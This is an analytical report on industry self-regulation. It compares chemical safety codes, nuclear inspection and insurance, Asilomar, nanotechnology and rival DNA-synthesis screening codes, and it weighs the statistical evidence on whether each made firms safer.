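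The chemical industry created Responsible Care because of an accident, so pollution may be the wrong test. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a national commission recommended that oil and gas drillers set up a similar programme. Nobody had yet tested whether the original prevented accidents, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

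The study used data on 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001. It counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and found 304. Members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for other plants. But members' plants were also larger, and probably more dangerous to begin with.

To correct for self-selection, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed a factor that made firms more likely to join Responsible Care but did not directly affect their accidents. They used the share of a firm's toxic emissions covered by a separate law on hazardous air pollutants. A firm that had to cut these emissions anyway could join at little extra cost. Equipment for cleaning exhaust air does little to stop a worker from falling or a tank from bursting, so the law should not have directly changed the number of accidents.

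*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used this instrument and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. The table gives the paper's estimates for members' plants.

| Yearly accidents per 100 member plants | Without the code | With the code |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
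| Accidents in chemical processes or involving breaches related to the code | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 |

These figures cannot all be right. Every accident in the second row is also in the first, so the second cannot have more. The estimates also imply that members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as other plants if they had not joined, which is hard to believe. The first two reductions are statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the reduction in fatal accidents is not significant.

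Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme. They estimated that membership prevented 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of roughly 30%. Matching cannot correct for differences researchers do not observe, but this lower estimate is more plausible. They calculate that even at this rate, the code prevented about $180 million in damage a year.

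If the code reduced accidents but not pollution, the likely reason is that members mostly did what was already in their interest, and preventing accidents saved them money. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that fewer accidents mean lower insurance costs and less liability, and that workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Managers can also prevent some accidents just by being more attentive, and requiring each chief executive to sign an annual report encouraged them to be. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment and saves the firm little, especially where the emissions are legal.

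### What changed after outside certification

Outsiders had trouble finding out whether members kept their promises. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 Responsible Care plants with nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58% of the plants responded, and that only 17% of those answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the group repeated the survey two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

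The association eventually required independent auditors. The Tuck School of Business partly credits King and Lenox's research, which the industry at first resisted. The programme also got new leaders and a system for disciplining members. Members had to obtain certification between 2005 and 2007 and renew it every three years.

Li and colleagues used this change to test whether certification prevents accidents. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in members' accident rates after 2005 with the change at other plants. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any difference between the two changes is the effect of certification. The method removes the effect of any constant difference between the groups.

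Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect of third-party certification on accidents in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, which covered 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. They had reached the same conclusion in a draft that covered 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010. But accidents are so rare that both analyses could easily have missed a modest benefit.

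The draft also repeated Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's test for the later period and found that Responsible Care no longer reduced accidents. Other firms may have caught up with members, or the code may have worked only while managers remembered Bhopal. Whatever the reason, certification may have had little left to improve.

Certification may have done more to reduce pollution. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. According to Li and colleagues, a 2013 draft by the same three economists found that once certification began, members cut pollution by more than other plants did. This finding is tentative because results in this field have changed between draft and publication. It would make sense, though, because auditors should matter most where members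 gain little from keeping their promises, and members gain less from cutting legal emissions than from preventing accidents.

### A better reputation without better members

Barnett and King asked whether Responsible Care protected chemical firms from one another's accidents. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured someone, and tracked the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations for five days after each one. They excluded Bhopal because it was so extreme.

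Their measure, the abnormal return, is the difference between a share's return and what it would usually have been given how the rest of the stock market performed. If a share normally rises 1% when the market does but falls 0.1% instead, its abnormal return is −1.1%. An average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about that much in the years between Bhopal and Responsible Care.

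| Period | Loss to other firms after an average accident |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | about 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | negligible |

Bhopal apparently made investors treat a small accident as a warning about the whole industry, and this effect faded after the code began. Barnett and King tested whether it faded because people were forgetting Bhopal, but the time since the disaster did not explain the change. Because the code began only once, they could not rule out every other event in the industry around 1990 as the cause.

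More persuasive evidence comes from comparing accidents at members of the trade association with accidents at non-members. Before the code, members' accidents hurt other firms more than non-members' accidents did. After the code began, this difference disappeared. Members gained no more protection from others' accidents than non-members did, so all firms benefited from a code that only some paid for. Barnett and King say they cannot explain why members accepted this.

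Other studies disagree about how much one chemical firm's accident hurts its competitors. *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995) found that other chemical firms' losses after Bhopal were small and later fully reversed. Brown, Corbet and colleagues found substantial losses among direct competitors after a number of American chemical accidents. Fear of such losses may have mattered more than their actual size in persuading firms to act together.

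Barnett and King think the code worked mainly by reassuring people. Members gave thousands of plant tours, talked to local officials and helped one another respond to accidents, while the association spent millions on advertising. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears. Because none of this requires a company to pollute less, a code can protect an industry's reputation even if its members perform no better than other firms.

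King finds this combination worrying. In *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, from the Tuck School of Business, he calls the programme a financial success but warns that such schemes may gain "undue credence" with regulators and the public. He worries most about pollution. For accidents, the reassurance may have been partly justified, because members may have become safer in the code's early years. Share prices cannot show whether members became safer, because they reflect what investors expect an accident to cost other firms, whether or not those firms are safe.

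A code that calms the public without making firms safer also weakens the pressure that led firms to write it. Once an accident at one member of Responsible Care no longer affected the other members' share prices, they had less reason to worry about each other's accidents or to complain about a careless member.

### From routine emissions to rare catastrophes

Every large plant had to report its emissions every year, so researchers could discover that Responsible Care had not reduced pollution. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Measuring a code's effect on catastrophes is even harder. Suppose a plant without the code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and the code halves it. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data cover 7,929 plant-years at members' plants, so the expected number of catastrophes there would be about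 0.8 without the code and 0.4 with it. The most likely number is zero either way, so a study of this size could not show whether the code had halved the risk or had no effect.

Researchers can count smaller accidents instead of disasters, but these may have different causes. A company can install guard rails to prevent falls and still ignore rising pressure in a tank. Accidents in chemical processes are a better guide to the risk of another Bhopal, but of Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's estimates, those for process accidents make the least sense.

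The evidence on who joins probably carries over better to new fields, because it depends on how firms respond to public opinion rather than on how often disasters happen. Large and well-known firms have more to lose from a catastrophe in their industry, and risky firms have more use for a good reputation. So if nobody checks whether members follow a code, membership is poor evidence of safety in a new field too.

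Whether members would take more care is less certain. Judgment-proof members, which could not pay for all the harm they might cause, might take precautions that also protect the company from ordinary accidents, as chemical firms may have done, but neglect those that matter only in a disaster that would bankrupt them.

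## Comparative histories: nuclear power, aviation, biology and nanotechnology

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the accident frightened the public and regulators became much stricter, which hurt profits and slowed construction across the American industry. By the end of the year, the country's nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Researchers cannot study accidents this rare with the statistical methods that work for chemical emissions, but they can trace the history of the same firms before and after an accident.

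Joseph Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because any badly run plant could now ruin the owners of all the well-run ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes an early response by the utilities. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, evidence in the case began to expose the operator's bad practices and the manufacturer's poor quality control. Other plant owners pressured the two companies, which abruptly settled out of court. The settlement protected the industry's reputation but didn't make any plant safer.

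### How INPO inspects and rates plants

Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers and managers on loan from other utilities. The team watches the operators work, compares the plant with INPO's written objectives and grades it from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO shares the grades with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. Rees describes a yearly meeting at which the executives learn how each plant has done, in front of their peers.

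INPO follows each plant's data between visits. In the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place says these data range from the performance of single components to the number of incidents. A station with three reactors, such as Oconee in South Carolina, can compare the reactors with one another, and the company's head office can compare all its plants with the rest of the industry. If INPO finds a large enough gap, it tells the plant in writing what to improve.

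Responsible Care also relied on peer pressure, but its members graded themselves, so an executive at one of its meetings could not know which of the others had the worst record. INPO's grades come from outsiders and use the same scale for every utility, so the utilities know which of their peers to pressure.

The utilities were also easier to organise. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO had 27 members at the time, and they had given it "ample authority" to demand changes from any of them. They all ran similar machines for the same purpose, whereas chemical companies make thousands of different products. In 1979 most were also regional monopolies, so a utility could tell another how it had fixed a faulty valve without losing customers, which firms in a new technology can rarely do.

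INPO cannot close a plant, but the NRC can, because it issues the licences. Trout cites an episode from Rees's book in which INPO leaked damaging information to the regulator and so brought about the dismissal of a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer. Neil Gunningham and Rees have argued that INPO's system also needs a constant threat of stricter regulation to keep it going. This is self-regulation in that no law requires a utility to obey INPO, but a utility that ignores it can end up facing the NRC, which has much more power.

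The NRC and INPO work closely together, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in which the United States describes the safety of its reactors to other governments. This close relationship helps INPO when a utility resists, but it could also make the NRC less inclined to look for INPO's mistakes.

### Insurance before and after the accident

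After Three Mile Island, the utilities also founded a mutual insurer, a company owned by its policyholders. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) pays for damage to members' plants and for the power they cannot generate during repairs. It insures only members of INPO and uses INPO's inspections when setting premiums. A utility with a poor grade therefore pays higher premiums every year, even if it has not had an accident.

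In the 1950s, utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy liability insurance, clarified who would have to pay after an accident, and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers then pooled their funds in what is now American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which covers harm to people outside the plant. ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge to the premium where it finds problems. Its ratings agree reasonably well with the NRC's reports and with INPO's private safety index, so its inspectors are probably noticing real differences between plants.

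None of this prevented the Three Mile Island accident. ANI may have reduced the number of accidents, but nobody can say by how much. Trout takes that accident as a sign that mutuals do better than insurers with outside shareholders, especially when a whole industry needs to act together.

Shared liability achieved little on its own either. In 1975 Congress required every reactor owner to contribute up to $5 million if an accident anywhere cost more than the insurance would pay. This gave each utility a financial stake in the others' safety, but they set up nothing like INPO in the four years before Three Mile Island. Trout suggests that the timing of the payment mattered, because the utilities owed nothing until after a disaster.

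The sums may also have looked too small. A government study of 1975 had estimated one serious core accident in every 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). With about 70 reactors, the expected cost of the new rule was at most

70 ÷ 20,000 × $5 million = $17,500

a year for each reactor. Few managers would have set up an industry inspectorate to save that.

Insurers thought accidents were much more likely. Trout cites a 1981 study that calculated from their premiums that they were allowing for one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years, a rate fifty times the government's figure. At that rate the yearly cost would have been $875,000. A later study for the NRC compared both estimates with the record of actual incidents and found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

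That is good evidence that insurers can price a rare catastrophe, though it is slightly weaker than it looks. The insurers had seen Three Mile Island by 1981, whereas the government's experts wrote before the accident. Insurers also charge extra when they are unsure, so the premiums may overstate the losses they expected. They have also limited how much they could lose, and ANI's maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, is not substantially higher than it was in 1957.

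### Whether the plants became safer

No American power reactor has suffered a core meltdown since 1979, in roughly 4,000 reactor-years of operation. If the risk had stayed at the insurers' estimate of one meltdown per 400 reactor-years, there should have been about ten. That is too many to put down to luck, so either the estimate was much too high or the plants became a lot safer. The comparison is possible only because the starting risk was so large. At one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, nobody would have expected any in this period, so their absence would not be evidence for either explanation.

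INPO is one of several possible reasons for the improvement. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, the NEI, credits the utilities' own culture, the regulator, INPO and a change in how the NRC weighs risks. The NRC also made plants replace equipment and retrain operators after the accident. Every plant went through these changes over the same years, so there is no group of reactors without INPO to compare them with.

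INPO and the regulator also both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's lid, leaving a thin steel lining to hold back the cooling water.

The system now has to take in companies very different from its founders. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining INPO, though at least one has joined (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*). The start-ups are building different designs and compete with one another for investors and customers, so they have more to keep from their peers than the old utilities had. Most have no working reactor for INPO to grade. They share the industry's reputation, but that has never been enough by itself to make a small firm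 pay for precautions.

### When insurers make firms safer

Insurance can make firms more careless because somebody else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout sets two conditions for insurers to do enough to outweigh it. Firms' incentives must have a flaw that an insurer could correct, and the insurer must have the means and the motive to correct it.

The standard case is a judgment-proof firm, like the earlier example, which had assets of 100 and spent nothing to prevent an accident costing 1,000. Suppose the law requires this firm to buy full insurance, and the insurer can see how careful the firm is and charges a premium equal to the expected damage. The chance of an accident is again 10%, 5% or 2%, depending on how much the firm spends on prevention.

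| Spending on care | Premium | Total cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 30 | 20 | 50 |

The firm now spends 30, the same as a firm that could afford to pay for the accident. If the insurer charged everyone the same premium, the firm would go back to spending nothing. Trout criticises the American government's terrorism insurance scheme for charging roughly flat rates, and cites evidence that it has made insurers less careful than similar schemes abroad have.

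The law has to require firms to buy liability insurance, because a firm with too few assets to pay damages has little reason to buy a policy that protects strangers. The law should also stop large companies from insuring themselves through a subsidiary, since the subsidiary answers to the company whose risks it is supposed to judge.

Insurers also work harder when a few clients could each cause them very large losses. People in the insurance industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than the rest. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent releases sometimes seems to have increased pollution, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced accidents. An insurer can let small, frequent claims accumulate and then adjust its prices, but it has to act before a catastrophe happens.

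The insurer must gain more from preventing harm than from hiding it. Some cyber insurers, for example, have supplied clients with lawyers who conceal damaging information about security failures. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, because lawyers can then save a firm less money. Under a negligence rule, an insurer that covers a whole industry has a reason to keep the industry's usual standard of care low, since courts tend to judge each firm by what the others do. Such an insurer will help the worst firms catch up but may not want the best ones to improve.

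Trout thinks mutual and specialist insurers do the most to reduce losses. A mutual's policyholders own it, so they keep the savings from any accident they prevent, and they can watch one another. Having few rivals also helps, because an insurer that pays for safety research may otherwise lose the newly safe client to a competitor that paid for none. Three car insurers with about 80% of the market were able to support a joint research institute that crash-tests cars, but Trout regards such cooperation as exceptional.

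Finally, insurers have to know that the risk exists. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they covered terrorism under ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they then raised prices so sharply that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Life insurers had planned for epidemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, but business-interruption insurers had not considered long lockdowns and lost heavily.

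Nuclear power meets nearly all of these conditions, but many other dangerous technologies do not, which is partly why it is a good example but an uncertain guide to the others. Insurance is especially poorly suited to deliberate misuse, so the case for insuring a reactor does not easily extend to a DNA supplier, whose main worry is a malicious customer. Trout's framework also rests mostly on economic theory and on cases that other scholars had already identified as successes or failures. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

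### Aviation and firms that may not survive

Most of the people killed in an aeroplane crash are the airline's own customers, whereas a reactor accident mostly threatens neighbours who never chose to deal with the operator. Trout argues that this difference affects how much safety depends on liability and insurance. Airlines would have a reason to be careful even if nobody could sue them, because passengers can avoid an airline they think is dangerous, but a nuclear plant's neighbours can't put the same pressure on its operator.

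Trout notes that demand for air travel has fallen after fatal accidents, so airlines also share a reputation. In the 1920s, American aircraft makers and airlines responded to public fear of flying by asking for a law. In 1926 Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which introduced federal pilot licences and aircraft inspections. Such a law solves the free-rider problem because no firm can opt out. Firms that value their industry's reputation may therefore skip self-regulation and lobby to be regulated, as many DNA suppliers now do.

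Nancy Rose found in 1990 that airlines with lower profits tended to have worse safety records. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric have modelled a reason for this, which Trout discusses. In their model, a firm that goes bankrupt loses its future profits as well as its present assets, and firms consider this potential loss when deciding how careful to be.

If the uninsured firm with assets of 100 also has future profits worth 700 today, an accident would cost it 800. Its expected total cost is 80 if it spends nothing on care, 50 if it spends 10, and 46 if it spends 30, so it spends 30, even though it could never pay for the harm in court. But if the firm has only a 5% chance of surviving even without an accident, the expected value of those profits falls to 35, and an accident would cost it 135. Its expected total cost is then 13.5 with no care, 16.8 with spending of 10, and 32.7 with spending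 of 30, so it goes back to spending nothing.

A regional monopoly that expects to sell electricity for forty years resembles the first of these firms, while a start-up that will run out of money in eighteen months unless its next test succeeds resembles the second. This is another reason to doubt that industries full of start-ups will repeat INPO's success, even where all the firms agree about the danger. Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance would help much. They argue that it delays the cost of an accident, and they would rather require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. Trout replies that such a requirement would bring more firms close to bankruptcy, and that an insurer can also inspect firms, do research or refuse coverage.

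### Physicists, biologists and the Asilomar conference

Jia Yuan Loke, working for the Center on Long-Term Risk on a summer fellowship, looked for cases in which private groups had tried to limit the dangers of a technology with little help from government. He collected 20 leads, spent an hour or two on each, and scored them on whether private groups led the effort, whether the danger fell on outsiders, and whether the effort concerned a technology. Seven seemed close enough to AI to be useful. He dropped one of them, the Air Commerce Act, for lack of information, leaving six.

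He judged two the most successful, and neither involved companies. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard began persuading colleagues to keep their work on nuclear fission from reaching Germany. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed to withhold a measurement of how carbon absorbs neutrons, which physicists needed to judge whether graphite would work in a reactor. The National Academy of Sciences and the journals later organised a system for holding back sensitive papers. German physicists relied on a misleading measurement of their own and chose heavy water over graphite, though historians disagree about how much the American secrecy contributed.

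The other success was the Asilomar conference of February 1975. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried about putting genes from a tumour virus into bacteria that can live in the human gut. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments. At Asilomar, in California, about 140 people, most of them scientists, agreed on precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. Some well-known scientists, including James Watson, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, objected to how the meeting reached its decision and voted no.

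Loke thinks a major motive was to keep outsiders from regulating the research. If so, the scientists succeeded only in part. The National Institutes of Health soon made the recommendations a condition of its grants, so they bound nearly every university laboratory but not companies that took no federal money.

In 1975 there were hardly any biotechnology companies. The scientists at Asilomar risked delays and lost publications, but almost none of them had profits to give up. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first such companies, a year later. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Loke quotes, wrote in 2004 that a voluntary agreement would by then be far harder, because the field had grown and commercial pressure had made it more competitive. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that researchers can agree on restraint before an industry exists, but much weaker evidence about whether companies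 would.

Loke found that self-governance was more likely where the danger was already prominent, the field was small, and government looked ready to step in. Support from eminent scientists and from journals and other gatekeepers also helped. The two successes had nearly all of these advantages, though Szilard faced no threat of regulation. Synthetic biologists lacked a gatekeeper, and their effort failed. Journals that tried to restrict dangerous papers between 2001 and 2011 had low to moderate success.

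He acknowledges that the list is weak evidence. The scores were quick and subjective, several of the cases come from biology, and he found it hard to separate the factors. He also looked for distinct efforts with a clear beginning, so he may have overlooked industries in which self-regulation grew slowly. The six cases do not include INPO.

### Nanotechnology without a disaster

Nanotechnology works with materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, where substances can behave in unfamiliar ways. By the 2000s companies were putting such materials into consumer products while toxicologists were still working out how to test them. Many lawyers and policy experts expected firms to regulate themselves. *Nanotechnology Regulation* (Malloy, 2011) examines the three reasons they usually gave: firms' fear of lawsuits, their fear of a public backlash, and their wish to be good neighbours.

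He thinks all three have some influence but that the influence of lawsuits is particularly weak. A person who falls ill has to show that a nanomaterial can cause the disease and that it did so in their case. The illness may appear decades after the exposure, when the records are gone and the manager who chose the material has probably collected a bonus and left the firm. American courts also exclude scientific evidence that does not meet a demanding standard.

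Liability can even discourage research, because a company that tests its product and finds a danger has produced evidence that a future opponent can use in court. Malloy warns that firms may likewise suppress a safer but more expensive design, because its existence would make the old one look negligent. This is a serious problem in a new field, where the firms' own tests may be the only ones.

Good intentions can also fail inside a company. A designer who wants to protect customers can avoid a hazardous ingredient only if they know it is hazardous and have the authority to replace it. An honest executive will pick the cheaper of two processes if nobody has included the cost of possible lawsuits in the estimate. People also make excuses for themselves. In one experiment that Malloy cites, people who would have found it costly to save energy decided that the energy shortage was not so serious.

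The chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense published a voluntary method for assessing the risks of nanomaterials. In 2008, in a programme Malloy calls "ill-fated", the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to report voluntarily what they knew about the nanomaterials they made. By the end of that year, 29 companies and trade associations had sent in data on 123 materials, but only four had agreed to help produce new safety data. The agency estimated that it had received no information on roughly 90% of the nanomaterials on the market.

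Surveys from the same period suggest that some companies had little to report. Aasgeir Helland and colleagues questioned 40 firms in Germany and Switzerland that worked with nanomaterials, and 26 said they did no risk assessment of them. Malloy cites this and similar surveys as evidence that firms often lacked the knowledge to protect even their own workers. The usual argument that industry knows its own risks best assumes that firms have assessed those risks.

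The record shows how little firms volunteer when they have had no accident, face no inspector and have no large buyer who asks. It does not show that nanotechnology firms were reckless, since no disaster has proved them wrong and some of the materials may turn out to be harmless. Malloy proposes that regulators require the best existing practices at once and tighten the rules as knowledge improves. He points out that several American air pollution rules already work this way, without waiting for a full assessment of the risk.

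### Four industries side by side

The table sets the nuclear and nanotechnology cases beside Asilomar and the early years of Responsible Care.

| | Nuclear power from 1979 | Chemicals from 1989 | Gene splicing in 1975 | Nanotechnology in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior accident | Three Mile Island | Bhopal | None, but some alarming experiments | None |
| Number of firms | Dozens, all similar | More than 100, very varied | A small circle of academic laboratories | Many, across many industries |
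| Liability | Compulsory insurance and shared losses | Ordinary lawsuits | Little | Ordinary lawsuits, very hard to win |
| Regulatory threat | Strong, from a regulator that could close plants | Moderate | Strong | Much discussed but distant |
| Powerful customer or insurer | The industry's own mutual insurer | None behind the code | The main research funder, and journals | None |
| Penalties | Bad grades, higher premiums, trouble with the regulator | None used in the first decade | Loss of grants, once the funder adopted the rules | None |
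| Result | Inspections that continue today, and probably safer plants | No clear fall in pollution, perhaps fewer accidents | Agreed precautions that became funding rules | Few firms took part |

In the two cases with the best results, someone outside the group could impose a serious penalty on a member who ignored the rules. This fits the models and the statistical studies. But those two cases also had the most uniform members and the strongest threat of regulation, and four cases are not enough to determine which of these factors mattered. The gene-splicing case also differs from the others because it involved scientists rather than firms.

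The cases are also selected in a way that makes it hard to tell whether accidents lead to safety codes, since people write histories of INPO and Asilomar because something happened there. Suppose that eight of 40 dangerous new fields produced a safety code, six of them after an accident. If only ten of the 40 fields ever had an accident, codes appeared in 60% of those ten and in 7% of the rest, which supports the idea that accidents lead to codes. If 30 had one, codes appeared in 20% of the fields with an accident and in 20% of those without, so codes were no more common after accidents. A researcher who studies only the eight fields with codes cannot distinguish these two scenarios, because six of the eight codes followed an accident in both.

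Loke's list includes failures, but a search for attempts at self-governance would miss industries where nobody tried, and these may well be the most common kind. Malloy names one possible example, the industry that made tetraethyl lead, an additive that makes petrol burn more smoothly. Workers who made it died of lead poisoning in the 1920s. Only a few companies controlled the business, and newspapers covered the deaths widely. The industry improved conditions in its plants but went on selling leaded petrol for another half century. An accident in a small industry can therefore lead firms to fix its cause without addressing the larger danger.

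Comparing the same firms over time is safer. Between 1975 and 1979 American nuclear utilities already had compulsory insurance, shared liability and a regulator that could close them down, and there were only a few dozen of them to organise. Yet they created INPO only after Three Mile Island, within nine months of the accident. Nothing else about the industry changed as much in that time, so the accident very probably made the utilities act. The insurer and the regulator explain why the utilities still had to take INPO seriously once the memory of the accident had faded.

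## Gene synthesis: a case study of competing safety codes

In November 2009, two groups of DNA suppliers adopted rival safety codes sixteen days apart. They acted without waiting for an accident, and no law required either code.

To fill an order, a supplier strings together DNA's chemical building blocks, checks the result and copies it in bacteria. Scientists at universities and drug companies use these genes to study cells and develop vaccines.

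A virus's genome contains the instructions for making the virus, and scientists have published the genomes of many dangerous ones. In 2002 researchers in New York made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence, without a sample of the virus, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Others recreated the 1918 influenza virus three years later. Someone who can't get a controlled virus might therefore try to order its DNA instead. They would still need a lot of laboratory skill, and experts disagree about how much of a barrier that is.

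### What a check involves, and what it costs

When an order arrives, software compares the requested sequence with the genes of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, a staff biologist works out what the sequence does, and the company confirms who the customer is, where they work and what they want the sequence for.

Most suspicious matches turn out to be harmless. Jonathan Tucker's *Double-Edged DNA* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010) gives an example. In July 2009 the American supplier Blue Heron received an order from a Japanese government laboratory for part of the genome of a newly discovered fever virus. The company concluded that the laboratory was probably developing a vaccine and filled the order. Blue Heron had flagged many such sequences by then and had never found a customer with bad intentions.

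Most of the expense of screening comes from the biologists who review orders. The German-led code of 2009 had people with doctorates spend up to two hours on some orders, which Maurer calls a significant burden in an industry where the average order cost $10,000. Tucker, however, thought screening was cheap compared with a supplier's other costs. If a biologist costs the company $100 an hour, a full two-hour review costs $200. The table shows what share of the company's revenue the reviews would take.

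| Average order | If 1% of orders need a full review | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| $1,000 | 0.2% | 2% |
| $200 | 1% | 10% |

Tucker estimated that about 1% of the market involved sequences from pathogens, but the software of the time also flagged many innocent orders, so the share of orders flagged was probably higher. Even so, the top row supports Tucker. Maurer's view makes more sense where profit margins are thin, and it gets stronger as DNA gets cheaper, because biologists' time doesn't get cheaper with it. When the US government asked for comments in 2020, respondents said that the cost of screening had risen markedly as a share of the cost of making short strands of DNA.

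### Slow rules and early volunteers

In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that suppliers check every order and that a central clearing house investigate suspicious ones. Congress acted that December, but only on smallpox, making it a crime to create the virus without permission, with a sentence of 25 years to life. The law's definition was so loose that it arguably covered the virus doctors use as a smallpox vaccine, and suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices.

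In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a small, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. Epstein and colleagues think suppliers probably took the story as a warning that the whole industry would suffer if somebody misused their product. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies founded a consortium to harmonise their checks. They also wanted to lobby for sensible rules before anything bad happened, and to avoid more laws like the one on smallpox. By October 2007 they had worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. But the consortium relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive.

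The US government moved more slowly. In December 2006 its biosecurity advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards and said federally funded researchers should buy only from suppliers that met them. A working group that officials set up in June 2007 chose voluntary guidelines instead. According to Tucker, officials worried that binding rules would hinder research, handicap American suppliers against foreign ones and go out of date. They did not publish a draft until November 2009.

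### Two codes in one month

Maurer, who uses the events of 2009 as one of his six main examples of private regulation, helped write the German-led code. In January 2010 he also published a letter on the subject with Markus Fischer, chief executive of Entelechon, one of the companies behind the code. Tucker's account is independent of Maurer's and differs from it in several places. Epstein and colleagues follow Tucker closely on 2009, so their agreement with him adds little support to his account.

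Entelechon and four other German companies formed a trade association, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), in April 2007. A year later they held a workshop in Munich, where the members agreed not to compete on biosecurity and to pool resources for a common screening system. By mid-2008 they had circulated a draft code. It would require a human expert to study any worrying match the screening software found.

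In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 and GENEART, proposed a cheaper alternative in which a computer would compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and nobody would have to study the matches. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". The industry divided by size at least as much as by country. Maurer attributes the cheaper proposal to an American trade association and describes a contest between German and American companies, but GENEART was German. This makes it harder to believe that European suppliers were simply more careful.

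Other companies objected that the automated method would catch less than the checks many of them already ran, and by September its supporters had backed down.

The IASB met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in early November (October, according to Maurer) to finish its code. US officials came to watch, as did AstraZeneca, one of the industry's biggest customers. Maurer says AstraZeneca would not endorse any particular level of effort, while Tucker reports that it already required its DNA suppliers to comply with screening guidelines. If both are right, AstraZeneca gave suppliers a financial reason to do something but left them to decide how much.

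All five IASB members adopted the code immediately. Maurer says two large Chinese companies followed within weeks, presumably to protect their access to Western customers, especially big drug companies. Tucker, writing a few months later, names only one, Generay Biotech of Shanghai. Neither gives direct evidence of why a Chinese company would sign, so the most striking sign of customer pressure in this case is partly a guess.

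Blue Heron and GENEART refused to sign because the code left important technical decisions to a group of experts who did not answer to the companies. On 19 November they joined DNA2.0, Integrated DNA Technologies and GenScript in announcing the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). These five companies had more than 80% of the world market for synthetic genes and had written their own protocol in private.

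By then the large companies had abandoned the idea of screening without experts. The IGSC protocol required a person to review every worrying match. Members also had to refuse orders for the most dangerous viruses and toxins and keep their records for eight years. Maurer and Tucker both consider the two codes almost identical in substance.

Surprisingly, the biggest suppliers ended up with a code about as strict as that of the companies outside the IGSC, which had less than a fifth of the market. A visibly weaker code would have been hard to defend while a major customer, government officials and *Nature* were all paying attention. Staff at the large companies may also have preferred the checks they were used to. These companies met in private, so their reasons can only be inferred.

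The codes still differed in who controlled them. Any company could help draft the IASB's code, but only IGSC members had a say in changes to the IGSC's code, and smaller suppliers worried that the IGSC would ignore their interests.

### The government's cheaper standard

Eight days after the IGSC's announcement, the US Department of Health and Human Services published its draft guidance. The department proposed that suppliers look mainly for pathogens and toxins that American law already controlled, a narrower group than either private code covered. Maurer says the big American suppliers lobbied heavily for the guidance.

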